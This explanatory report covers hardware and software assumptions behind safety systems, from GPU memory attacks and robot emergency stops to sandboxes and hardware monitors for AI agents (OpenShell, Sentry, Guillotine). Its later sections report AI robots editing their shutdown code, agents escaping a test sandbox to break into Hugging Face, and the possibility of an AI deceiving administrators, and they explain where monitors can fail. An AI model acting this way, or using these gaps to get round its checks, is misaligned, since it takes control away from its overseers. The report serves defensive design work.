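The attacker in this experiment had to run code on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share a GPU. The GPU's error-correcting memory was also off. Nvidia responded by urging customers to turn it on, according to The Hacker News (2025). Lin and colleagues found that turning it on can slow AI models by up to 10%.

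The Hacker News (2026) reported in April on three new attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that could not only corrupt data but also give an attacker control of the host computer. GPUBreach corrupted the GPU's records of which program may use which memory, then exploited bugs in Nvidia's driver. Because it needed both a hardware weakness and driver bugs, either better memory or a better driver could have stopped it.

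Tom's Hardware reported that the researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6, a common type of memory, and found most of them vulnerable. They could not yet compromise cards with two newer types of memory. The outlet lists an IOMMU as a defence against GDDRHammer and GeForge because it keeps the GPU out of the rest of the computer's memory. A designer can also use an IOMMU to meet seL4's assumption about devices, though it does not repair bugs in a driver.

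Error correction now looks weaker as well. *GPUThor* (September 2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on GPUs, and calls error-correcting memory an insecure defence for GPUs. Error-correcting codes can fail when several bits in the same word flip. None of these attacks targeted seL4, but its proof that programs cannot change each other's data assumes that memory keeps what the kernel writes to it.

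### Processors that give wrong answers

Chips can also break the assumptions without any attacker. Some processors occasionally return a wrong result and carry on without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Operators of large data centres noticed it because they run so many machines:

| Company | Year of report | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2021 | A few faulty cores in several thousand machines |
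| Meta | 2021 | Hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines |
| Alibaba | 2023 | 3.61 faulty processors in 10,000 |

At Alibaba's rate, a data centre with 10,000 processors would have a 97% chance of containing at least one that is faulty. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each company ran its own tests and could count only the faults those tests revealed.

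Meta's study, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit and colleagues, 2021), traces some missing files to a single processor core. The core computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1 to the power of 52 right. A program used such calculations to work out the sizes of compressed files. When the result was 0, the program treated the file as empty and left it out.

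These faults don't fit neatly into the IEC's two categories. They count as random hardware failures because they come from manufacturing defects or wear in individual chips. But a faulty core may make the same mistake each time it receives the same numbers, much like a bug. Google's *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) describes a core that encrypted data wrongly and then decrypted it with the matching error. A self-check on that core would have passed, but decrypting the same data on any other core produced gibberish. Repeating a calculation therefore helps only if a different core does it, which roughly doubles the amount of computation.

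AI training is especially exposed to silent corruption because thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks. Google wrote in its 2023 report on its Gemini models that it expected such corruption to affect training every week or two. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta attributed 6 of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to silent corruption, or one every nine days, counting only the cases it identified.

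It is unclear how much undetected errors matter. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), by Jeffrey Ma and colleagues, compared faulty machines with healthy ones doing the same training. Most of the calculation errors were small, but some models still ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines, and some errors caused sudden jumps in the training loss, which measures how badly a model is doing. A monitor can watch for such jumps, but if a model ends up with different weights without one, there is no obvious sign to detect.

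### CHERI: bounds that the processor checks

One response is to build more of what software needs into the hardware. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, adds protection against memory errors. Programs find data in memory through pointers, which on ordinary processors are just addresses. If a program has a pointer to a 100-byte message and a bug makes it read 200 bytes, the processor usually returns all 200. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, which exposed secret keys on web servers, was a missing length check that allowed reads like this.

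A CHERI pointer also contains the limits of the memory it refers to and what the program may do there. The processor checks these on every access and stops the program if it violates them. A hidden tag bit marks each valid pointer, and the processor clears the tag if a program tries to forge a pointer or widen its limits. Software still has to set the limits. If a program allocates one large block and divides it between several messages without narrowing the pointers, the hardware will let it read past the end of one message into the next.

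CHERI can protect far more code than anyone could prove correct. Microsoft's security researchers estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. In a 2021 Cambridge study, one engineer adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software in three months by changing some 1,600 of them (0.026%). CHERI gives much weaker assurance than a proof, since software can still do the wrong thing within the limits CHERI sets, but it takes a tiny fraction of the work.

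CHERI pointers take up twice as much space as ordinary 64-bit ones. On Morello, a prototype that Arm released to researchers in 2022, standard test programs at first ran about 15% slower. The Cambridge team estimated that a mature design could reduce the slowdown to 2 or 3%. Companies such as Codasip and SCI Semiconductor have since developed commercial CHERI processors, including small ones for embedded devices, but CHERI has not reached mainstream phones, laptops or servers.

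Stopping a program at the first memory error is acceptable for a web server, which can restart, but for a flight computer only if something else can fly the aircraft in the meantime.

### Closing timing leaks and verifying the processor

Preventing timing leaks also requires support from the chip. To keep one program from learning about another through the cache, the kernel has to erase the traces a program leaves there before switching to another. Nils Wistoff and colleagues tried this with seL4 on a simple open-source processor in 2021. Erasing the traces in software alone was slow and incomplete. They then added a single instruction that resets the relevant parts of the chip, which closed all five leaks they had measured and needed almost no extra circuitry. However, this research processor is much simpler than those in servers, and it may have other leaks that they did not measure.

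A more ambitious approach is to prove the processor correct too. In 2021, Andres Erbsen and colleagues at MIT did so for a small device that switches a light on and off over a network. Their proof covers the application, the drivers, the compiler and the design of the processor as one system. The proof of each layer uses exactly what is proved about the next, so the layers can't depend on conflicting assumptions about each other.

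The Computing Research Association's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) observes that this approach leaves much less code for people to audit, although they can still make mistakes in what remains. A proof of a circuit's design can rule out design errors, but not physical faults such as a manufacturing defect in one chip or charge leaking between rows of memory.

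### Where the remaining defects are

The developers of seL4 know of no case in which the verified code departed from its specification in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. In that time, they found small defects in every kind of code and assumption that the proofs left out, including boot code and assumptions about hardware. CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof, has a similar record. Fisher and colleagues recount that a testing tool found 325 bugs in various C compilers. The few in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware.

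A proof thus removes nearly all mistakes of one kind, code that does not match its specification, and its list of assumptions shows engineers where to look for the rest. Some of seL4's assumptions are much harder to check than others. A careful reader can check 340 lines of assembly in a few days, but the assumption that "the hardware works correctly" covers billions of transistors that no user can inspect.

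Designers can make the proof's assumption about the chip easier to meet by using error-correcting memory and repeating critical calculations. They can also run untrusted programs on a separate processor with its own memory, so that those programs can't leak the monitor's secrets through a shared cache or flip bits in a neighbouring row of the monitor's memory. This requires a second computer and a link between the two, which also needs protection.

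## Robot emergency stops: from cut power to safety-rated software

Many factories now have a separate safety computer that can stop a machine whatever its main controller does. Until 2002, the main American standard required switches, wires and relays, rather than such a computer, for any emergency stop that cut the power at once. Newer rules let most machine builders use either. Builders of humanoid robots have less choice, because a robot that balances on two legs falls over when it loses power and so needs working software to stop safely.

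### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1 is the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. NFPA 79, from the National Fire Protection Association, is its American counterpart. Both sort stops into three categories, which NFPA (1997) defines as follows:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Off |
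| 1 | Its motors bring it to a halt under control | Off |
| 2 | Its motors bring it to a halt under control | On |

A Category 0 stop is the simplest but not always the quickest. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) explains that a machine without power keeps moving until friction overcomes its inertia, which can make an injury worse. For example, a belt running at 2 m/s coasts for 4 metres if friction alone slows it at 0.5 m/s². If the motor brakes it at 4 m/s² instead, it stops in half a metre.

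The controlled stop needs a working motor drive, so a designer may add a timer that cuts the power after, say, 0.6 seconds, whether or not the belt has stopped. If the drive fails to brake, the belt travels 1.2 metres at full speed before the timer acts, then coasts for another 4 metres. The total is 30% further than if the power had been cut immediately. Many robot arms avoid part of this problem with spring-loaded brakes that close when the power goes off, much as a reactor's control rods fall when the electromagnets holding them lose current.

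An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1, because Category 2 leaves the motors powered. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes an emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure", a backup to guards and interlocks that should keep people safe before anyone has to press a button.

### What the rules used to exclude

In 1997, NFPA 79 allowed "only hardwired electromechanical components" in a Category 0 emergency stop. The stop could not depend on a network or on electronic logic, "hardware or software", so even a logic chip with no program in it was unacceptable. In a Category 1 emergency stop, electronics could control how the machine slowed down, but electromechanical parts had to cut the power at the end.

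Control Design's *Machine Safety Update* gives two reasons engineers had kept programmable controllers out of safety circuits. It is hard to anticipate how a solid-state device will fail unless it has sophisticated self-monitoring, and manufacturers had not developed adequate controls over who could edit the software. Relays also fail, for example when their contacts weld shut, but the contacts in a safety relay are mechanically linked so that the circuit can detect the weld and prevent a restart.

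Hardwired emergency-stop circuits were hard to troubleshoot on large machines. Control Design's *There's safety in machines* describes machines that had 20 emergency stops wired in series. When one opened the circuit, the machine stopped as it should, but finding which one could take a while.

### The changes of 2002 and 2006

The 2002 edition of NFPA 79 kept the old rule but made an exception for electronic logic and networks, which could now carry a Category 0 emergency stop if a testing organisation had approved them for that use. After any single failure, the system had to shut the machine down safely, keep it off until someone corrected the fault, and not start it unexpectedly after the repair. It also had to give people the same level of protection as a hardwired system. As Control Design quotes the clause, software could trigger the stop, but electromechanical parts such as relays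 still had to cut the power.

European standards changed more gradually. Ives (2006), in *Explaining the changes in the 2006 version of BS EN 60204-1*, writes that the 1998 version of the standard discouraged programmable safety systems but did not ban them. The June 2006 version explicitly accepted them and dropped the remarks about programmable systems and networks from the clause on emergency stops. Ives worked for Pilz, which sells safety controllers, and he welcomed the change.

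IEC (2016) revised its requirements for safe torque off, a function that stops a motor drive from sending the pulses that make the motor turn, without opening a switch in the main supply. With this function, electronics can replace a relay even in the last step of a stop.

The arguments for the American change were mostly about engineering and cost. J.B. Titus, who represented Siemens on the NFPA 79 committee, told Automation World that the standard was catching up with technology developed in Europe. Process plants had also used electronic safety systems for years, and the controllers had improved. According to Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003), a safety controller has several test points in each logic circuit, usually more than one device that can interrupt each output, and a power supply designed to fail predictably. IEC 61508 gave designers a method for developing such systems, and the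 new edition of NFPA 79 listed it as a reference.

None of these accounts compares accident rates for the two kinds of circuit. The closest evidence is from Johnson & Johnson, which had 23 worker amputations in 1982 and by September 2006 had gone more than 14 months without one. But that improvement followed a whole safety programme, so it is weak evidence about controllers. The committees seem to have accepted a good argument about design, backed by experience in other industries. That was reasonable, but it doesn't show that programmable stops had a better safety record than relays.

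Many American customers kept ordering hardwired stops. Vince Gunkel of Heller Machine Tools liked the new controllers because changing a program is much easier than rewiring a work cell. Tom Tomack of the packaging-machine builder Klockner Bartelt stayed with relays because programs are also easier to change without permission.

The switch that a person presses is still a physical device. Draft changes for the next edition of NFPA 79 keep the ban on emergency stop switches that are flat or exist only on a screen (NFPA, 2025). They also add legged robots to the standard's examples of industrial machines.

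### How ISO 13849 rates a stop circuit

Once regulators accept both relays and software, they need a way to compare them. The usual standard for machinery is ISO 13849-1, from the International Organization for Standardization, which applies to the safety-related parts of control systems, whether electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or mechanical (ISO, 2006). It grades a safety function by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest), according to how often the function fails dangerously. Level c covers 100 to 300 dangerous failures in 100 million hours, level d covers 10 to 100, and level e covers 1 to 10.

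The grade depends on four things:

- the architecture, such as whether there is one channel or two;
- how long the parts last on average before they fail dangerously;
- the share of dangerous faults that the circuit's own diagnostics detect;
- the measures against common-cause failure.

The designer scores the circuit's protection against common-cause failures using a checklist, with points for separating the cables, using different technologies, protecting against voltage surges and so on. A two-channel architecture needs at least 65 points out of 100.

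Suppose a stop circuit has one relay that fails dangerously once in 50 years on average. Adding a second relay helps, but a fault that nobody detects stays in the circuit until the other relay fails too. The table gives a simplified calculation for a machine with a 20-year life, assuming that 2% of each relay's failures have a cause that disables both:

| Circuit | Dangerous failures in 100 million hours | Level |
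|---|---|---|
| One relay | 228 | c |
| Two relays, diagnostics detect 60% of faults | 41 | d |
| Two relays, diagnostics detect 90% | 14 | d |
| Two relays, diagnostics detect 99% | 5.5 | e |

In the last row, common causes account for more than four fifths of the failures, so better diagnostics would hardly help further. The table also shows why computers fitted into this scheme so easily, since they can test themselves constantly, as those in the CANDU reactors do.

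The calculation covers random failures. For software, the standard prescribes methods instead of a failure rate, as with the IEC's integrity levels. A relay circuit and a software-based one can therefore both reach level d on different kinds of evidence.

Robot arms have their own standard, ISO 10218. ISO (2025) published the third edition of its first part in February 2025, and CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025) replaced the 2011 European version a month later. The revision gives more detailed requirements for individual safety functions and adds cybersecurity. The standard's second part incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, including limits on how hard a robot may press or hit someone. These rules suit an arm bolted to the floor, which can brake and hold its position without power.

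### A robot with no safe way to lose power

A Category 0 stop creates a new hazard with a humanoid, because the robot can fall over. If a robot 1.7 metres tall and weighing 70 kilograms toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second, or 16 mph. From a lean of 5 degrees, the fall would take only about 1.2 seconds. These figures are rough because a real robot would partly fold at the joints, but a person standing beside it could be badly hurt.

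A humanoid robot, like the 737 MAX's stabiliser, has to reach a safe position before it loses power. The robot can do this by kneeling, sitting or lying down. Its emergency stop therefore has to be Category 1, which cuts power only after the robot has stopped. Freezing on its feet would be a Category 2 stop, because the motors need power to keep it upright, and the rules don't allow Category 2 for emergency stops.

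During the few seconds of a controlled stop, the robot needs its balance software, the sensors that measure its tilt and joint angles, its motor drives, and its battery, so all of these are part of the emergency stop's trusted base. The battery may be the easiest to back up. If kneeling takes 2 seconds at 1 kilowatt, it uses 2,000 joules. A small spare battery can store that much energy, but it must also be able to deliver 1 kilowatt.

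The software is harder to make safe than the hardware, because a software fault may be the reason someone pressed the button. Suppose 1,000 emergency stops include 900 where a person came too close and 100 where the balance software went wrong. A stop that relies on the balance software may work in the 900 but fail in any of the 100, and more reliable chips would not prevent those failures.

One remedy is to apply the Simplex idea and give the robot a second, much simpler controller that can only make it crouch, with its own processor and tilt sensor. A hardwired timer could cut the power if the robot hasn't reached the ground in, say, 3 seconds. But a malfunctioning robot walking at 1.5 metres per second could cover 4.5 metres in that time, and its fall could reach another 1.7 metres. In the worst case, people would have to stay more than 6 metres away to be safe, compared with about 2 metres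 if the button cut the power immediately. A designer who expects people to work close to the robot might prefer a shorter timer and accept more falls.

Current standards do not fully cover robots that balance actively. IEEE (2025), an engineering association's report on humanoids, finds that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable when standing still. In a proposal for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, lists three gaps: ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover factories.

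ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill these gaps. ISO says it applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers robots on legs or wheels in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, but not robots in homes or robots steered by remote control. By June 2026 it was a committee draft open for consultation. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that a matching European standard is planned. Until ISO 25785-1 is published, manufacturers have to justify their own solutions to the problem of falling.

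### A button that the robot can ignore

A red button on a robot's back looks the same whether it opens a circuit or only sends a message. If it sends a message, the robot's main computer may read the button through an input pin and pass the reading to a program that stops the motors. The button then does nothing if the program crashes, and an update that renames the input could also disable it.

If an AI system controls a robot and has permission to edit files on the computer that runs its stop routine, it can change what the stop button does. An AI told to finish a delivery and fix whatever interrupts it might treat the stop routine as a bug, even if it has no wish to avoid being stopped. In experiments, AI models controlling robots have sometimes altered the code that was supposed to shut them down.

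Such a button is not an independent safeguard, but a software-based stop can be. A safety controller can read the same button with its own program on its own processor, and send the drives a stop command over a connection that the main computer cannot block. The main computer may read the safety controller's status, but it must not be able to change the controller's program or limits. For a humanoid, the safety controller must also be able to lower the robot to the ground by itself. If kneeling depends on the main computer, the main computer can still prevent it.

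### Faults that cross layers

A controlled stop passes through much more of the robot than a power cut does. Feng and colleagues divide robots and similar systems into four layers:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Sensors, motors, power supply |
| System and middleware | Operating system, drivers, message buses |
| Algorithm and decision | Perception, planning, AI models |
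| Cloud, edge and data | Updates, training data, shared models |

Their main point is that faults rarely stay in the layer where they began. For example, a cloud update might give a humanoid the wrong weight for a new gripper, so its balance program calculates its posture from the wrong centre of mass. The robot still walks well enough because it corrects small errors at each step, but when someone presses the stop button, it leans too far as it kneels, and falls. Every motor has worked as commanded, and testing the button alone would not have revealed the fault.

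Feng and colleagues also separate recoverability from robustness, since a robot usually can't undo a physical action. They propose measuring recoverability by deliberately introducing faults and recording how often the robot's fallback routine succeeds and how long it takes, which would be a good way to test a humanoid's emergency stop. By the arithmetic used for reactor trips, supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successful stops in a row under realistic faults. Few developers will want to drop an expensive robot that often, though they could do much of the testing in simulation if it is accurate enough.

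The survey covers attacks as well as accidents. For example, an attacker can shine false signals at a lidar, the laser sensor many robots use to measure distance, and stop it from detecting an obstacle. Feng and colleagues therefore want engineers to analyse safety and cybersecurity together. This analysis should also check that the robot's hardware limits don't rely on the same lidar.

### Nvidia's Halos for Robotics

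Some companies now sell the parts of a combined design together. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, which includes a computer with built-in safety features for running AI models, a board for connecting sensors, and a layer of safety software. Another component uses cameras mounted around the workplace and AI agents to control how a robot behaves. The first customer is Agility, which is adding parts of Halos to the system that detects people near its humanoid, Digit.

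Detecting people early makes sense for a robot that takes seconds to stop, because it can slow down or kneel before anyone is close enough to be hit if it falls. The external cameras may also detect people the robot's own sensors miss. But a safeguard that relies on machine learning for perception is hard to verify, as Bloomfield and Rushby argued about cars.

NVIDIA calls Halos the industry's first full-stack safety system for robots that use AI. That is a marketing claim, and its own announcement describes a product that was still on the way to certification:

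| Part | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI computer, sensor board and software | The testing company TÜV Rheinland was inspecting whether they were ready for certification |
| Main chip and core safety software | Another testing company, TÜV SÜD, had inspected them against a standard for road vehicles |
| NVIDIA's inspection lab | An American accreditation board had accredited it |
| Agility's Digit | Final certification by a third party was still to come |
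| Core safety software for the robot computer | Available to developers in early access |

The accreditation means that the lab is competent to inspect systems like these, not that any robot has passed. Certifying the parts won't establish whether Digit is safe, because how it stops depends on its legs, load and balance software. Because Halos combines AI and safety computing, the certifiers will also have to check that a fault in the AI functions cannot disable the safety functions.

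### What the EU will require

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It extends the definition of a safety component to include software that performs a safety function and is sold separately. It doesn't require a hardwired emergency stop or forbid a programmable one.

The regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against both accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence when anyone changes that software. Records of changes and of each version of the safety software must remain available for five years after installation. These rules address Tomack's old worry about unauthorised edits. A stop button whose program the robot's own AI can rewrite would be hard to reconcile with them.

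Machines designed to operate with some autonomy or with behaviour that evolves must meet further rules. Their control systems must not take them beyond their defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct the machines at all times. An outside body must assess any safety function that uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this includes a neural network that stops learning before it leaves the factory, as a system for detecting people might. If it doesn't, some of the safeguards that are hardest to verify could reach the market with only the manufacturer's own assessment.

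## AI agents in data centres: software sandboxes and separate monitoring hardware

A robot's stop button is little use if the robot's own AI can rewrite the stop function, and the barriers around AI agents in data centres can fail in the same way. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got past the software isolating their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two months later, the chip company NVIDIA announced a safeguard that monitors agents from a separate processor.

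### How an agent runs

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to find out why its website has become slow. The work goes in a loop:

1. A program on an ordinary processor sends the AI model the task and a list of tools it can use.
2. The model, which usually runs on GPUs, replies with text. The text may be a request to use a tool, for example to read yesterday's server log.
3. The program carries out the request. It may need the network, and it may need credentials, the passwords and keys that prove it has permission.
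4. The program sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next step.

The model only produces text. Harm becomes possible when the program acts on it, so an engineer can put a barrier at several points around the loop:

| Where the barrier sits | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training the model to refuse certain requests | The model behaves in new situations as it did in tests |
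| Surrounding program | Asking a person before deleting files | The agent can't change the program |
| Operating system | A sandbox that limits files and network addresses | The kernel has no flaw that the agent can exploit |
| Separate processor | A gateway between the agent and the model | All the traffic passes through the gateway, which recognises what to stop |
| Building | A switch that cuts the power or the network cables | Someone decides to use it, and no copy runs elsewhere |

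Barriers lower in the table are harder for the agent to reach, but they have less information about what the agent is trying to do. The surrounding program can identify the agent's attempt to delete the folder of old invoices, but a power switch can't distinguish it from any other use of electricity.

### OpenShell: permissions in software

NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on 28 September 2026, has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that restricts what an agent can do, and Sentry monitors the agent from separate hardware. In its announcement, NVIDIA (2026) cited several AI companies' reports of agents escaping from test environments and concluded that agents need independent security controls.

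OpenShell permits nothing by default, so an administrator writes a policy that grants the agent what its task requires, such as reading one folder of logs and contacting two servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, each sandbox has a supervisor program that checks outgoing requests against the policy, while controls in the operating system's kernel restrict the agent's files and processes. If the retailer's agent tries to query the payment database, the supervisor blocks the request. NVIDIA emphasises that these checks run outside the agent's process, so nothing the model writes can influence the decision.

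An agent can also ask for more permissions. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging service Slack, so employees can approve or reject these requests. This keeps a person in charge of exceptions, but someone who has approved 50 harmless requests in a day may not read the next one carefully.

OpenShell's trusted base includes the policy, the supervisor and the host computer's kernel. This is normally the Linux or Windows kernel, both of which are vastly larger than seL4 and have no comparable proof. A flaw in the kernel could let an agent escape its sandbox even if OpenShell's own code were perfect.

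OpenShell also leaves some harms to other safeguards. Trend Micro's *What OpenShell Gets Right, What NemoClaw Still Can't Fix* praises the isolation but objects that OpenShell doesn't inspect the messages agents send each other through their tools. One agent might read false instructions on a web page and pass them to a second agent, which then emails a customer list to a stranger. If the second agent has permission to send email, neither agent has left its sandbox or broken its policy. Trend Micro has an interest in finding gaps because it sells security products, but this gap is to be expected, since a sandbox limits what an agent can access and doesn't judge how the agent uses that access.

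### Sentry: software on another processor

Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit, which is a small computer with its own processor and memory, attached to a server's network connection. In NVIDIA's design, the model runs on Vera Rubin systems, the agent's program runs under OpenShell on separate Vera CPUs, and BlueField-4 sits on the only path between them.

The connection between an agent and its model is a good place for a monitor, because the agent needs the model to choose each new step. Sentry's gateway inspects the traffic in both directions and can block it. Sentry also examines the host's memory directly to see what is running, so it doesn't depend on the agent to report its own behaviour. *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, a technical note on a related product, reports that BlueField-4 can also intercept file traffic.

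Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* explains that Sentry enforces preset boundaries and is not a universal off-switch, although its headline uses the popular description of a hardware "kill switch". NVIDIA (2026) calls Sentry a "security software framework". Its gateway is built on Envoy, an open-source program for directing network traffic. Like any software, Sentry can contain bugs, and people have to configure and update it.

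If NVIDIA ran the same program on the host, it would apply the same rules and reach the same decisions. Moving it to BlueField-4 makes it much harder for an agent to interfere with those decisions. The benefit is the independence that a runtime monitor needs from the controller it watches, and it is easiest to see by comparing different faults:

| What goes wrong | OpenShell alone | OpenShell with Sentry |
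|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a flaw in the kernel to leave its sandbox | No protection left | Sentry can still cut the agent off, if it recognises the breach |
| An administrator gives the agent access to payroll records by mistake | The agent can read them | The agent can still read them if both follow the same policy |
| The agent deletes the wrong records with a tool it may use | The deletion goes ahead | The deletion goes ahead unless Sentry recognises it as abnormal |
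| A bug stops Sentry from working | No effect | OpenShell's ordinary limits still apply |

Separate hardware helps a lot with the kernel flaw but hardly at all with the mistaken policy, which is a systematic failure that both safeguards can inherit. One remedy is to have different people set each safeguard's limits, using different information. For instance, the security team could base Sentry's rules on a list of data that no agent should ever touch, while the team that owns the agent bases OpenShell's policy on the agent's task.

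Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* notes that one company supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. Sentry can still be useful, but sharing a supplier creates more ways for one cause to affect both safeguards. For example, if NVIDIA used the same key to sign updates for both, an attacker who stole that key might be able to replace the software on each.

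Sentry is also optional and needs supported hardware. OpenShell can run on other companies' processors, so a business can adopt the platform with only its software safeguards.

### What the monitor has to recognise

Some of Sentry's rules need no judgement. For example, a gateway can apply the rule "This agent may contact only these two servers" to every request. But the retailer's agent can also do harm while contacting only permitted servers, and detecting that requires some idea of normal behaviour. According to Hardwareluxx, Sentry can use specialised AI models to look for deviations from it. Like guards that use machine learning to detect road conditions, those models may be as hard to verify as the system they guard.

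Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when agents make many requests. Suppose a company's agents make a million requests a day, ten of them harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones. The detector will usually catch all ten, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about 1 alarm in 100 will be real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours a day, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts.

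Cutting false alarms to one in 100,000 would leave about ten a day and make half of all alarms real, but stricter criteria usually miss more harmful requests. The designers of Auto GCAS put avoiding interference first, but someone guarding a dangerous agent might reasonably put preventing harm first and accept frequent interruptions.

NVIDIA also says in a press release that security companies' models for checking agents ran up to 20 times faster on a new chip from another product line than on existing systems. A faster detector can check more requests before they go out, but it isn't more accurate unless the company uses the extra capacity to run a larger model.

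### Milliseconds, seconds and half an hour

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its software boundary. Infosecurity Magazine and Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) both rely on the company's account of the quarantine, and neither reports an independent test. A useful test would measure the time from the harmful act until nothing more leaves the machine. If NVIDIA's figure is counted only from Sentry's verdict, it omits the time Sentry takes to detect the act and is of little use for judging the total delay.

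Other stopping mechanisms are slower. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that a link with the business-software company ServiceNow lets a customer revoke an agent's access everywhere within seconds. OpenAI has a rule for its staff, who must pause flagged activity within 30 minutes unless it proves to be a false alarm. The table gives the most data that an agent could send in each period over a network link of 10 gigabits per second, a common speed in data centres:

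| Mechanism | Time allowed | Data that could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic quarantine | 5 milliseconds (an example) | 6 megabytes |
| Revoking the agent's access | 5 seconds (an example) | 6 gigabytes |
| Pause by staff | 30 minutes | 2,250 gigabytes |

A password fits in one small message, which an agent can send within 5 milliseconds. A safeguard against leaked secrets therefore has to check each request before letting it through, because a later quarantine cannot undo the leak. Stopping the agent within seconds would still prevent most of the harm from a large data theft or a long series of break-ins.

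NVIDIA's time is how long a machine takes to apply a rule, whereas OpenAI's includes the time people take to decide whether an alarm is real. The two approaches would work well together. A machine could pause the agent at once, and staff could have half an hour to decide whether to let it continue. With OpenAI's rule alone, the agent may keep working while staff decide.

Pausing first makes sense only if stopping is safe, which it often is for an agent that writes reports or code. But an agent moving money between two accounts could be quarantined after it has taken the money from one and before it has added it to the other. Banks already handle this in software by treating both changes as a single operation that either finishes or changes neither account. An agent running a chemical plant would need something closer to a humanoid's controlled stop, with a simpler controller ready to take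 over.

Cutting off the model doesn't stop work that the agent has already started. If it has launched a script that deletes 100 files a second, the script can delete another 60,000 in the next ten minutes without further input from the model. A complete stop therefore also has to halt the agent's programs and close its network connections.

### Guillotine: designing the processor for the guard

Sentry adds a monitor to computers that NVIDIA designed mainly for speed. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) instead proposes a computer designed from the start with the expectation that the AI model will attack it. The design combines a hypervisor, a program that controls what other software on a machine can do, with processors, physical switches and laws designed to support the hypervisor.

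Guillotine's chip would have model cores to run the model's code and hypervisor cores to run the guard. On an ordinary server, the guard and the software it controls share caches and other circuits, which is how attacks like Spectre can leak secrets between them. In Guillotine, the hypervisor cores would have their own memory. No wires would connect the model cores to it, so they physically couldn't read it, and the guard wouldn't need to enforce a rule against it.

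A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its contents, run it one instruction at a time, or turn it off. It can also lock the model core's memory so that the model can't add new program code.

To use a GPU, a disk or the network, the model writes a request to a small area of shared memory and sends a signal. A hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself and puts the result in the shared memory. The hardware limits how many signals get through, so the model can't overwhelm the hypervisor core with them.

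Keeping the cores apart also simplifies the guard's software, which doesn't have to divide one processor between competing programs. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to prove that software correct, and cite seL4 as a precedent. This is a fairly pure example of co-design, because separating the cores makes the proof easier and removes some of the assumptions about shared hardware that seL4's proof relies on.

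Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens | How people reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works under the normal restrictions | – |
| Probation | The guard limits inputs or outputs, or records more | By changing the settings |
| Severed | The model loses all its connections, but people can still examine its memory | By changing the settings |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and a mechanism disconnects the cables | By reconnecting them |
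| Decapitation | The mechanism damages the cables | By replacing them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | They can't |

The intermediate levels may be the most useful, because people are more willing to use a safeguard when using it by mistake does little harm. Disconnecting the model also preserves evidence in memory that a power cut would erase, such as what the model was calculating when the alarm went off.

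The guard's software can tighten the isolation by itself but can't relax it. Any three of the seven administrators can also tighten it, while relaxing it takes five. An AI would therefore have to deceive five administrators to get its isolation relaxed. It would also have to deceive five to prevent the administrators from tightening it, because any three who weren't deceived could still do so.

If each of the seven administrators independently had a 10% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling at least five would be about 1 in 5,700. Like any product of failure probabilities, this figure assumes that the failures are independent, but a convincing forged report could fool all seven at once. The voting rule also lets any three administrators shut down the service by mistake or out of malice, which is a deliberate trade-off in the design.

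The guard and the administrators' console regularly exchange a signal called a heartbeat. If either stops receiving it, the system goes offline. Losing contact with the administrators therefore leads to the safe state, just as a reactor shuts down when its control rods lose power. But a broken cable between the console and the guard can also shut down the model, so an operator would probably want two cables.

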